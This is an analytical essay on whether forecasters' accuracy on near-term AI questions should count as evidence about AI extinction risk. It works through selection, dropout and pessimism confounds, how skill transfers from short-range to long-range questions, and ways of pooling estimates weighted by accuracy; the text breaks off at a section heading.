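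Hours spent on a project are a particularly poor measure of interest in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week follow-up to the XPT, held in April and May 2023, in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics tried to find the source of their disagreement. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, but this doesn't show that the sceptics were more interested in AI. All of the worried participants were domain experts, so they had probably done much of their reading beforehand, while nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. FRI also noticed that sceptics were more likely to meet deadlines and answered email more readily, which suggests that the hours partly measured conscientiousness. Hours spent on AI before the study began would be a more useful measure.

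Work experience is better because it varies within the camps and isn't just a proxy for worry. The superforecaster with the machine learning PhD thought AI was very unlikely to kill everyone. Another participant wrote on Astral Codex Ten that most of the worried people they met had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning. These are anonymous comments from people with opinions to defend, but they show that people can have technical training without being very worried, or be worried without much training. AI Digest also asked its respondents about their experience, so it could compare worried and unworried people with similar backgrounds.

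Accuracy on unrelated questions helps show what kind of advantage forecasters worried about AI extinction have, if any. If they beat others on AI but are only average on elections and commodity prices, close attention to AI is a likelier explanation than good general judgement. If they are ahead on both, general skill is the better guess. Questions about hydrogen and carbon capture help test a third possibility, that some people expect every technology to advance quickly. Those people should do well on the AI questions and badly on the hydrogen and carbon capture ones.

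A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post said that several of the worried participants in the 22-person study had geopolitical forecasting records as good as the superforecasters' or better. The commenter still expected the sceptics to do slightly better as a group on questions outside AI.

All these controls are limited because interest in AI is hard to separate from understanding of it. Studying AI may teach someone how the systems work, and that understanding may make them both forecast better and worry more. Controlling for study would then remove the link the analyst was looking for. The analyst should control only for the advantage of having heard the news. The XPT offers a rough way to do this. If the worried participants were more accurate on AI questions in the first round, when everyone forecast alone, but not in the last, they had probably just heard news such as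 the Minerva result earlier. A lead that lasted would be harder to explain this way, though participants who ignored their teammates' comments would have kept any disadvantage they started with.

### Recruitment and dropout

Inviting some people for their past accuracy and others for their knowledge of a risk can create a correlation that doesn't exist among forecasters in general. Take 400 imaginary people, half of them skilled forecasters and half worried about AI, with no relationship between the two. Skilled people tend to join because they like tournaments, and worried people because they care about the subject. Those who are neither mostly stay away:

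| Type of person | Invited | Share who join | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and worried | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Skilled and unworried | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Less skilled and worried | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Less skilled and unworried | 100 | 5% | 5 |

Among the tournament's participants, 60% of the skilled people are worried about AI, compared with 89% of the less skilled, and the correlation between skill and worry is −0.29. This correlation reflects who entered the tournament, since people who lacked skill needed another reason to take part, usually worry about AI. It therefore doesn't show that good forecasters in general are calmer about AI.

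Recruitment like this can also hide a real link between skill and worry. If the invited group instead had 140 people who were both skilled and worried, 140 who were neither, and 60 in each of the mixed groups, skill and worry would have a correlation of 0.4. With the same joining rates, the participants would number 84, 24, 24 and 7, in the order of the table. About 78% of the skilled participants and 77% of the less skilled would be worried, so the link would disappear.

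Dropout can instead raise the correlation. If there are again 100 people of each type, and 80% of the skilled and worried stay to the end because the subject interests them and their teammates vote them prizes, while only 40% of everyone else stays, the remaining people show a correlation of +0.17 where there was none at the start. The correlation rises when the rate for the skilled and worried times the rate for people who are neither exceeds the product of the two mixed groups' rates, and falls when it is smaller. These products are 3% and 16% in the first example, and 32% and 16% in the dropout example.

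Nobody knows these rates for the XPT, but Karger described some of the people who declined. Three superforecasters told him that they didn't think the risks were serious, wouldn't enjoy forecasting them, and preferred to do crosswords or read. He also told Rodriguez and Harris that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to spend 50 hours forecasting them, though this concerned him less because the experts' estimates resembled those in earlier surveys. If he is right about both groups, the XPT was missing some of the least worried people and some of the most worried.

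Losing both ends makes a correlation smaller. If the standard deviation of risk estimates falls to a fraction u of what it would have been, a true correlation r becomes

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation (r) of 0.3 in the full population would shrink to 0.21 in a sample with 0.7 times the spread (u = 0.7). FRI's 2023 follow-up study would inflate the correlation instead, because FRI picked people from the two ends of the range and left out the middle. If u were 1.5, a correlation of 0.3 would grow to 0.43. With only 22 people, that would barely reach significance, so the study can't settle who forecasts better.

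A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed another selection effect. A long forecasting tournament is a normal hobby for a superforecaster but an odd thing for a busy academic to agree to, so the experts who said yes may be unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. The reader cited the experts' 51% dropout rate as a sign that many of them had second thoughts. Such openness would raise the experts' risk estimates without affecting what they knew about AI. A personality questionnaire could test this explanation, and the reader suggested recruiting another group of academics from unrelated fields, who would find the invitation just as odd.

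The way superforecasters are selected may lower the group's extinction estimates. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten who had managed a superforecaster in the Good Judgment Project recalled that this person often gave 0% to things that could realistically happen. The Brier score barely discourages this. If ten independent events each have a 5% chance, there is about a 60% chance that none of them happens, and then someone who answered 0% every time gets a perfect score and beats someone who answered 5%. Some people may therefore have become superforecasters partly through a habit that also produces very low extinction estimates. FRI could check this by comparing superforecasters' extinction estimates with how often they forecast 0% or 1% on ordinary questions.

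Participants' accounts suggest that those who stayed were not a random sample of those who started. One sceptic told Astral Codex Ten that they put a lot of thought into the first round, but lost interest when nobody on their team started a discussion, and asked to withdraw. They were also tired of rewording the same scepticism for each question, and thought the tournament felt a bit like a "push poll", a survey meant to change people's opinions. Another participant, commenting under FRI's announcement, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and doing less as their motivation faded. A third said they kept going because they had made a commitment, believed in forecasting and wanted the money. If careful people are more likely to finish and also forecast better, skill will vary less in the final-round sample than in the original one, which also makes a correlation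 harder to see.

Karger regards dropout as a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds, but not for the overall medians. He may well be right about the medians, but dropout could still distort the correlation between accuracy and extinction estimates. If accurate sceptics and inaccurate worriers left in equal numbers, for instance, the median extinction estimate might hardly move, but the correlation would be more positive among the people who stayed. Researchers could check for this by using the first-round forecasts, which FRI collected before most people could leave, to compare the correlation among those who finished with the correlation among those who didn't.

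Using first-round forecasts would also reduce the problem of copying. A biology expert in the XPT wrote on Astral Codex Ten that they had little to contribute on AI and "just went with what everyone else was predicting". The tournament's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so someone who knew nothing about AI could score well by copying the group. If they also copied the group's extinction estimate, they would have high accuracy and a middling risk estimate. A few dozen people like this would pull the correlation towards zero.

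Optional questions need a similar check, since people interested in AI probably answered more of the AI ones. FRI assigned each person a random subset of the shorter-run questions, so it can limit scoring to those assigned questions. Scores would be noisier, but they would depend much less on which questions forecasters chose to answer.

### General pessimism

Karger offered Rodriguez and Harris several explanations for why the XPT participants who worried about AI also tended to worry about biological and nuclear risks. Some people may think that the world is fragile and that governments will handle any crisis badly. Others may be too gloomy or too cheerful about everything, and Karger didn't think anyone could tell these two explanations apart. Some participants may also have expected AI to make biological and nuclear disasters more likely, in which case worrying about AI would raise their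 estimates of all three risks.

General pessimism can affect the correlation between accuracy and AI extinction estimates, depending on the questions used to measure accuracy. A pessimistic forecaster loses a little accuracy whenever a near-term disaster fails to happen, which pushes the correlation down. Pessimism has no obvious effect on accuracy on benchmark questions, but it can still obscure a link between accuracy and extinction estimates. Suppose half the variance in the estimates comes from general outlook, which is unrelated to accuracy on AI questions, and the other half comes from beliefs specific to AI. If accuracy has a correlation of 0.3 with the AI-specific half, its correlation with the whole estimate will be 0.3 × √0.5, or about 0.21.

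Comparing each person's AI estimate with their own estimates for other risks can help isolate the part of their concern that is specific to AI. For example, Erin gives a 3% chance of extinction from AI, 1% from engineered pathogens and 0.5% from nuclear war. Frank gives 0.3%, 0.1% and 0.05%. Erin's AI estimate is ten times Frank's, but so are her estimates for the other two risks, and each person's AI figure is about 4.2 times the geometric mean of their other two. If Erin turned out to be much better than Frank at forecasting AI benchmarks, it would be odd to treat her record as support for her view of AI but not for her view of nuclear war.

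FRI could run the same test on the whole sample by correlating accuracy on AI questions with nuclear extinction estimates. Skill at predicting benchmark scores shouldn't help much in judging the risk of nuclear war. If accuracy correlated as strongly with nuclear extinction estimates as with AI extinction estimates, the correlation would probably reflect forecasters' general outlook or who took part. A correlation only with the AI estimates would be harder to explain that way.

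This test can overcorrect if Karger's third explanation is right. Someone who expects AI to help terrorists build pathogens will give a high estimate of biological risk because of AI, and subtracting that estimate would remove part of their worry about AI. Natural risks such as asteroids avoid that problem, but experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same estimates for those, so they may not capture much of the difference in outlook.

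This outlook is partly about how hard it would be to kill everyone. One superforecaster wrote on Astral Codex Ten that AI was their main concern and that they agreed with the experts' figure of about 3%. They saw no room for a higher number because extinction would require leaving fewer than 5,000 survivors, so AI would have to reach remote tribes, desert nomads and billionaires in bunkers. A forecaster with the same expectations about AI who was less confident that bunkers would protect people could reasonably answer 10%.

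FRI's 2023 study mainly asked about existential catastrophe by 2100, which covered both extinction and a collapse with no recovery. The worried group ended at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. The study also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the medians were 32% and 1%. The gap between the groups is more than a quarter smaller on this second question, at 3.8 in log-odds rather than 5.3. Doubts about whether anything could kill everyone may therefore explain some of the disagreement, but most of it remains. It would be sensible to repeat any XPT correlation using catastrophe estimates, which depend less on whether the last few thousand people survive.

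### Forecasters known by name

People who argue about AI risk often point to forecasters who predicted recent progress and are also worried. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement made a careful version of this argument, citing a few strong performers whom Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had singled out from his forecasting contests. They included Samotsvety (a group of forecasters), the Metaculus crowd and possibly Peter Wildeford. All three gave higher estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe or extinction than the average superforecaster. The reader added that the sample was tiny, that these forecasters belonged to overlapping communities, and that the reader's own high risk estimate made such examples easier to notice.

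A list of successful forecasters can mislead even if everyone on it is excellent. Suppose 200 worried people and 20 unworried people publish forecasts about AI, because worried people have more reason to write about it. If both groups are equally skilled and 5% of each do very well, the public remembers ten worried successes and one unworried success. That ratio comes entirely from how many people in each group published. Counting the other 190 worried forecasters would reveal this, but few people remember them.

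People also tend to remember forecasts that pointed in the direction events took. AI has mostly improved faster than people expected, so someone who predicted rapid progress looks far-sighted, while someone who gave sensible probabilities and was right about a slow year gets little attention. Researchers can address this by scoring all the forecasts that people registered in advance.

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote *Language models surprised us*, has published a record of this kind. She filled in the AI Digest survey on 13 December 2024 and reviewed her answers a year later in Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where OpenAI's o3 announcement overtook her forecast about a week later. She did fine on OpenAI's risk ratings and slightly overestimated public concern. She wrote that she had "completely bombed" the revenue question, on which she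 had forecast about $17 billion and the three companies reached about $30 billion.

Cotra, an expert who is worried about AI, did not foresee everything, but her record isn't bad. Her worst miss was on revenue, where her forecast was still slightly better than the median of $16 billion. The median forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld were too low, so she must have been considerably more bullish than most respondents on those benchmarks. Only a full comparison with the other respondents would show whether that improved her score, and either way she is one person out of 421.

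She has also registered forecasts for the end of 2026. Her median for the three companies' combined revenue was $110 billion, and she gave a 20% chance that it would exceed $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion in July, according to Todd's figures, so her median will probably be too low again. She was about 80% confident that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems later got perfect scores.

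For the same date, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research and a 0.5% chance that humans would permanently lose control of some AI systems. She included these partly because people assume that anyone worried about AI expects disaster within the year. If humans keep control, her 0.5% will get a Brier score of 0.000025, and a sceptic's 0.01% will get an even lower one. Both scores are nearly perfect, so her record for 2026 will depend almost entirely on benchmarks, revenue and similar questions, as it did for 2025.

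A large set of records like Cotra's is useful evidence if the analyst starts with everyone who registered a forecast and only then checks who was worried. AI Digest's respondents form such a list, which includes hundreds of people whom nobody has singled out for being right.

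## Deciding how far near-term accuracy bears on extinction

Suppose FRI or AI Digest ran the full comparison, dealt with the confounds, and found that the most accurate forecasters were also the most or least worried about AI. That result should change other people's extinction estimates only if forecasting skill carries over to forecasting extinction. The skill would have to carry over from general questions to questions about AI, from forecasts a year or two ahead to forecasts several decades ahead, and from questions about how fast AI improves to questions about what it does to people.

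Some skill is probably lost at each step, and the losses compound. Suppose that skill at each stage has a correlation of 0.5 with skill at the next, and that nothing else connects the stages. The correlation between skill on general near-term questions and skill at judging the consequences of AI decades from now is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. Someone at the 84th percentile on general near-term questions would on average be at about the 55th at judging those consequences. With correlations of 0.8, they would be at about the 70th. Nobody has measured these correlations. A score based only on AI questions, which LEAP could provide, would skip the first step.

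### From general questions to AI questions

AI forecasting systems are a useful test of the first step because they now do about as well as the best humans on general questions. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from data series, such as share prices and economic statistics, and others from prediction platforms. In July 2026 the top system, built by Cassi AI, was only slightly behind the superforecasters' median forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated a p-value of 0.41 for the gap, so chance could easily explain it. On the platform questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

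A similar change has happened on Metaculus. According to Wilson, its professional forecasters beat the best team of AI systems by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, compared with 0.26 points in summer 2026. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026, including first. De Neufville, who works with a company that builds such systems, compares these tournaments to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AI systems are equal to humans.

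The human side of the ForecastBench comparison is also out of date, because FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that some of the platform questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, can be answered with just a sports database, and that the systems may be copying market prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the argument. But even if the systems are somewhat worse than FRI thinks, they are clearly good general forecasters.

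They have done much worse on AI itself. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September, though the result still awaits formal validation. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, so this miss alone wouldn't show much, but it counts for more because it followed low forecasts for MATH, FrontierMath and AI revenue. Still, all of these misses could reflect one mistake about how fast AI would progress. Alexander also reports that some experts don't think forecasters have any special problem with AI.

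The AI systems' errors are not independent evidence that AI progress is hard to forecast, because these systems learned from human writing and some can look up what human forecasters think. De Neufville thinks their main advantage is that they can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis. That works well for elections and share prices, but the historical record is less useful when a trend has just become steeper.

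Knowing a lot about AI didn't guarantee good forecasts either. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd himself gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He says his forecasts were low partly because he was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he predicted progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had corrected this by the end of 2025, and he says his forecasts became more accurate.

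If Todd is right about his own improvement, people can learn to forecast AI from feedback on AI questions. The AI Digest survey's median forecasts for several 2025 benchmarks were close, which suggests that AI progress is at least partly predictable. But skill at forecasting elections or commodity prices doesn't seem to be enough to forecast AI well. A superforecaster's record in geopolitics is therefore a weak reason to trust their view of AI. For the same reason, a correlation between general accuracy and extinction estimates, such as the XPT's, would be hard to apply to AI even if it were large.

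### From one year to several decades

Forecasters who do well on short-run questions may have picked up habits that hurt them on long-run ones. Nuño Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, gives the example of expecting things to change more slowly than most people think. This habit usually helps over a few months but could mislead forecasters over decades, and they may not notice, because they can see that an intuition works without knowing where it came from. Sempere, who belongs to the Samotsvety forecasting group, compares today's forecasters, who learned their craft during a period of fairly slow technological change, to startups that adapted to low interest rates.

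A habit of predicting no change can be accurate over one year but not over a lifetime. Suppose some major change has a 3% chance of happening each year. Someone who always predicts no change for the coming year will be right 97% of the time. The chance of getting through 75 years without the change is 0.97⁷⁵, or about 10%, so the same prediction for the whole period would probably be wrong. A forecaster judged only on one-year questions would have little reason to reconsider, because they would almost always be right.

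Rare disasters create a similar problem, because forecasters who put the risk near zero have the better record until the first disaster occurs. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or other large catastrophe. In that world, there is an even chance that the first catastrophe takes more than 34 years to occur, which is longer than anyone has run forecasting tournaments of this kind.

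There is little direct evidence on long-range forecasting. Sempere quotes Tetlock's 2015 view that nobody had shown any ability to predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and some lucky hits. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance by five years. Experts appear to have done better in a 2023 study that Sempere cites, with a Brier score of 0.07 on forecasts 25 years ahead, but they were forecasting slow-moving variables in world politics. A low score is easier to get on things that rarely change, whereas the extinction question is about whether something unprecedented will happen.

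Sempere also quotes a review of futurists' records by the writer Dan Luu. The futurists who did badly tended to apply one favourite idea to everything and rarely examined their past errors. Those who did well knew their subject in depth and had a record of learning from mistakes. This is some reason to trust people who have forecast AI carefully and revised their methods over people who just expected fast progress. But Luu studied predictions about technology and society in general, and none of the futurists had a record on extinction.

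Defenders of short-run scores reply that nobody has a better track record. Critics who dismiss these scores still need some basis for an estimate, and the usual alternatives are theoretical arguments, long reports and the opinions of famous people. Sempere accepts much of this argument and concludes that forecasting does reasonably well compared with the other methods people have used to think about AI.

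The reply justifies giving short-run accuracy some weight, but the weakness of the alternatives doesn't make it a stronger signal. Suppose a reader who puts extinction at 1% learns that the most accurate AI forecasters put it at 4%. If the reader thinks roughly a quarter of the forecasters' advantage carries over to extinction questions, they might reasonably move a quarter of the way in log-odds, to about 1.4%. Someone who thinks all of it carries over would move to 4%. The size of the correlation in a tournament can't show which of them is right.

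### From the speed of progress to its consequences

Forecasters who are accurate about AI benchmarks and revenue have mostly shown that they can predict how fast AI will progress. In a survey in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel to estimate the chance of catastrophe separately for a slow and a rapid scenario, which makes it possible to estimate how much speed matters for risk. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

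Let q be the chance of rapid progress. If these were the only two possibilities, a forecaster who accepted the median expert's figures for 2100 would have a total estimate of

risk = 10% × q + 2% × (1 − q)

The table applies the same calculation to the earlier dates. Its first and last rows are the median expert's own answers.

| Chance of rapid progress | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
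|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| 20% | 0.26% | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| 60% | 0.63% | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 100% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Someone who raised their chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60% would therefore raise their catastrophe estimate for 2100 from 3.6% to 6.8%, a factor of 1.9. Such a large change in their view of speed requires evidence six times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress, but the XPT's AI outcomes favoured the experts' forecasts by only about 4 to 1 after allowing for correlation.

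Even this large change would cover only part of the gap between the XPT's superforecasters and its AI experts, whose median estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 2.13% and 12%, a factor of 5.6. In log-odds, the step from 3.6% to 6.8% is a little over a third of that gap. Going from certainty about slow progress to certainty about rapid progress would raise the estimate fivefold, which is still less than 5.6. By these figures, disagreement about the speed of progress can't fully explain why the two groups differed, though the two projects recruited different experts four years apart, and some people's estimates surely depend on speed more than the median expert's.

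The calculation also leaves out everything between slow and rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in LEAP's first survey, the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for a middle scenario. (These are the figures whose wording commenters disputed.) The experts' overall median of 5% by 2100 would then fit a risk of about 4.4% in the middle scenario. If the chance of rapid progress rose to 60% and the other two scenarios shrank in proportion, the total would rise from 5% to 7.4%, a factor of only 1.5. This is a rough check, because medians from different questions don't have to be consistent with each other, but it suggests that the two-scenario version exaggerates the effect of speed.

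The catastrophe estimates also have to be converted into extinction estimates. In the XPT, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was a quarter of their median for catastrophe. If that ratio held in both scenarios, the catastrophe estimates of 3.6% and 6.8% would become extinction estimates of 0.9% and 1.7%. But rapid progress might make a catastrophe more likely to kill everyone. If a tenth of catastrophes ended in extinction in the slow scenario and three tenths in the rapid one, the extinction estimate would rise from 0.76% to 1.88%, a factor of 2.5. That is more than the factor of 1.9 for catastrophe, but still less than the roughly eightfold gap between the camps on extinction.

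Most of the remaining disagreement is about the risk within each scenario. Suppose two people both give rapid progress a 60% chance. One accepts the median expert's risk estimates of 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, and the other's estimates are 1% and 0.2%. Their total risk estimates are 6.8% and 0.68%, but they could make the same forecasts for every benchmark until 2030 and get the same scores.

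The panel's written reasons show where such differences come from. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would push governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Knowing how quickly models improve at mathematics doesn't help much in predicting whether governments would act in time.

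It is also hard to tell from benchmarks which scenario is coming true. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares published projections with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on the length of the tasks that AI completes there. At an 80% success rate, estimates of METR's time horizon based on the models' benchmark results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The AI 2027 scenario's projections were more than 100 times as long as the internal figures. A forecaster could therefore predict METR's measurements perfectly and still badly overestimate what AI can do in an ordinary research job. FRI's rapid scenario also requires AI to match the best humans at physical work, and a FrontierMath score of 94% is little evidence of that.

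AI forecasters may also be less reliable on the scenario estimates of extinction risk, because these are conditional forecasts, such as "if progress is rapid, how likely is a catastrophe?" Alexander reports that when FRI tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved since, but still ranked them below top superforecasters. So even if a system has caught up on ForecastBench, there isn't yet reason to trust it as much on conditional questions. Only one of the two scenarios can come true, so at least one of a forecaster's two conditional estimates will never be scored.

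### What 22 people expected to learn by 2030

In FRI's 22-person study, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues also looked for near-term questions whose answers would bring the worried experts and the sceptics closer to agreement. Their paper, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, reports that over the eight weeks the worried group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard.

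The participants proposed questions that would be answered by 2030 and estimated how much each answer would change their minds. They expected one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair of participants. One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Questions about progress in many AI capabilities and about AI's near-term economic effects, which make up most of the resolved questions in other tournaments, did not look like strong candidates for narrowing the gap.

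The sceptics' changes look very small when measured in percentage points. A sceptic who went from 0.12% to 1.2% would have raised their estimate tenfold but narrowed the gap by only about one point. On that measure, most of the narrowing has to come from worried people lowering their estimates.

Good questions were also hard to find because, on average, a question can narrow a disagreement only if the two sides disagree about its answer. Suppose a worried person who puts extinction risk at 20% would move to 28% if METR found dangerous capabilities and to 12% if it didn't. A sceptic at 0.12% would move to 0.2% or 0.04%. If both think the finding has a 50% chance, the gap between them will be either 27.8 or 12 percentage points, which averages 19.9, the same as before.

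Now suppose the sceptic gives the finding only a 10% chance, and would move to 0.75% if it happened and 0.05% if it didn't. If the real chance is 30%, halfway between the two people's estimates, the gap will shrink to about 16.5 points on average. Worried and unworried people in the XPT made very similar short-run forecasts. This matters because when both sides expect the same things, the results can change everyone's estimates without bringing the two sides any closer on average.

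Both groups thought powerful AI was likely. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90%, and the worried group's was 88%. If all the risk comes from worlds with such AI, the worried group's estimate within those worlds was about 23% and the sceptics' was about 0.13%. The ratio between the two estimates is practically the same as it was before limiting them to those worlds, so agreeing on whether powerful AI arrives removes none of the disagreement about risk.

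The two groups differed widely on what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. However, their estimates of the risk over the next thousand years were fairly close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being.

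The 5% figure depends on 22 people's guesses in 2023 about how they would react to future news. A shock might change their minds more than they expected. Other researchers might find better questions, and Rosenberg and colleagues invite readers to try. But a group that spent weeks looking for near-term evidence on AI risk found little that it expected to matter much. Ordinary benchmark questions, which nobody designed for that purpose, are therefore probably not very informative about extinction.

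### Whether accurate AI forecasters have earned trust on risk

The best argument for trusting the more accurate forecasters on extinction is that many of the failed near-term forecasts and many of the low risk estimates rest on the same assumption. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics relied to some extent on the idea that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. Forecasters who applied that idea to AI progress were repeatedly wrong. If it led to bad forecasts of benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, a low extinction estimate that rests on it should lose some credibility too. Those who expected rapid progress may have better understood what kind of technology AI is.

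But the assumption has been more accurate outside the AI companies. Todd, who thinks almost everyone underestimated AI, notes that he and most other forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP or employment by now. So the people who expected slow change were wrong about the technology but, so far, right about the economy as a whole. Extinction would require both very capable AI and an extreme effect on the world, and the evidence supports the more worried forecasters much more on AI's capabilities than on its effects.

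*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Some forecasters built strong reputations by taking steep trends in AI capabilities seriously and by reasoning about how AI systems might become misaligned, that is, pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Nardo argues that politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine how AI turns out, and that these forecasters have a worse record on those subjects. Extending a trend line can't show how the public will respond to a serious AI accident, or whether the United States and China will negotiate.

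Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions from 2021 by Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would become systems that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then agents. He was also about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. But he expected a big surge in AI propaganda, an internet split into ideological camps, and AI that changed people's political views, which mostly didn't happen or happened less than he feared. *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, predicted that China would centralise its AI companies and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

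This evidence covers only one forecaster and his co-authors, and Nardo sorted the predictions into hits and misses after the fact. Political predictions are also harder for everyone, so a fair test would compare Kokotajlo's with those that other people made in 2021. Still, on propaganda, ideological division and persuasion, he expected AI to do more damage to society than it has. If accurate AI forecasters tend to make this kind of error, their catastrophe estimates could be too high even though their capability forecasts were good.

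Part of Nardo's argument also supports the opposing view. Nardo says these forecasters did well at predicting misalignment, among other things, and that is closer to predicting extinction than predicting benchmark scores is. A forecaster who understood early how AI systems might go wrong deserves some trust on how often those systems will develop dangerous goals, which was one of the main disputes in FRI's 22-person study. But that forecaster might know no more than anyone else about whether governments will react in time.

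Some people would instead trust the sceptics more. One reader of Rosenberg and colleagues' post suggested that the worried side relies on long arguments because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why the future will be different. Another reader thought this was probably right, but replied that if a complicated argument fails to persuade a group of smart people with good predictive records, it probably isn't good enough. The superforecasters' records on AI were not good, which weakens that reply. It also assumes that people who forecast well are good judges of long theoretical arguments, which nobody has shown. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest studying whether trust in such arguments correlates with forecasting accuracy. A clear answer would make near-term records more useful for judging extinction estimates.

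Questions about AI's effects would more directly test how forecasters reason from the speed of AI progress to its consequences. LEAP's survey of May and June 2026 included several, such as whether AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, slightly above the median expert's 62%, so the superforecasters were not generally more relaxed about harm from AI. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031, which implies an overall chance of roughly 16% to 18%. That is likely enough to produce useful scores within a few years, although a single event would be little evidence of anyone's skill.

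Political questions can resolve sooner. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. FRI ruled that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. A forecaster who had expected governments to intervene soon would have been right about the politics but received no credit, so FRI would need many such questions to identify who understands how societies respond to AI.

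## Weighting individuals by accuracy instead of comparing camps

The XPT's published median estimates of AI extinction risk were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. Someone who thinks accuracy on AI questions is some evidence of accuracy on extinction risk can take a weighted average of everyone's extinction estimates, with each person's weight based on their own record, instead of choosing between the two medians.

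### Weighted averages

All the usual averages have weighted versions. For a weighted mean, multiply each estimate by the person's weight, add up the results and divide by the total weight. For a weighted median, line the estimates up from lowest to highest and add up the weights until they reach half the total. For a weighted geometric mean of odds, average the log-odds and convert back to a probability. If Lᵢ is the log-odds of person i's estimate and wᵢ is their weight,

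pooled log-odds = Σ wᵢLᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The ordinary mean suits a reader who thinks that one of the forecasters is right but can't tell which. If the true risk is equally likely to be 0.4% or 3%, the overall risk is 1.7%. The geometric mean of odds suits a reader who treats every estimate as a noisy measurement of the same risk, too high or too low by some factor. The median suits a reader who expects a few careless answers.

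Another advantage of the geometric mean is that if news doubles everyone's odds, the pooled odds double too, so it makes no difference whether people update before or after pooling. Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, show that under certain assumptions geometric pooling gives the same answer as a Bayesian who treats other people's opinions as evidence. When everyone starts from a common prior, the arithmetic mean can do this only in trivial cases. The calculations below mostly use the geometric mean of odds.

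### Weighting the camps

The superforecasters' estimate is about 0.4% and the experts' is about 3%, or −5.52 and −3.48 in log-odds. Averaging the log-odds gives −4.50, or 1.1%. Doubling the experts' weight raises the result to 1.5%, and doubling the superforecasters' weight lowers it to 0.8%. The choice of which camp gets double weight therefore changes the result by about a factor of two.

Counting people instead of camps also changes the pooled estimate. If each of the XPT's 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts counts once, and each person is assigned their camp's estimate, the superforecasters get three quarters of the weight and the pooled estimate is about 0.7%. The superforecasters get more weight because FRI recruited more of them, not because of their accuracy.

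Weighting by camp also gives everyone in a camp the same weight, so an expert who was badly wrong about every benchmark gets the same extra influence as the best forecaster in the tournament.

### How far individual weights can move the estimate

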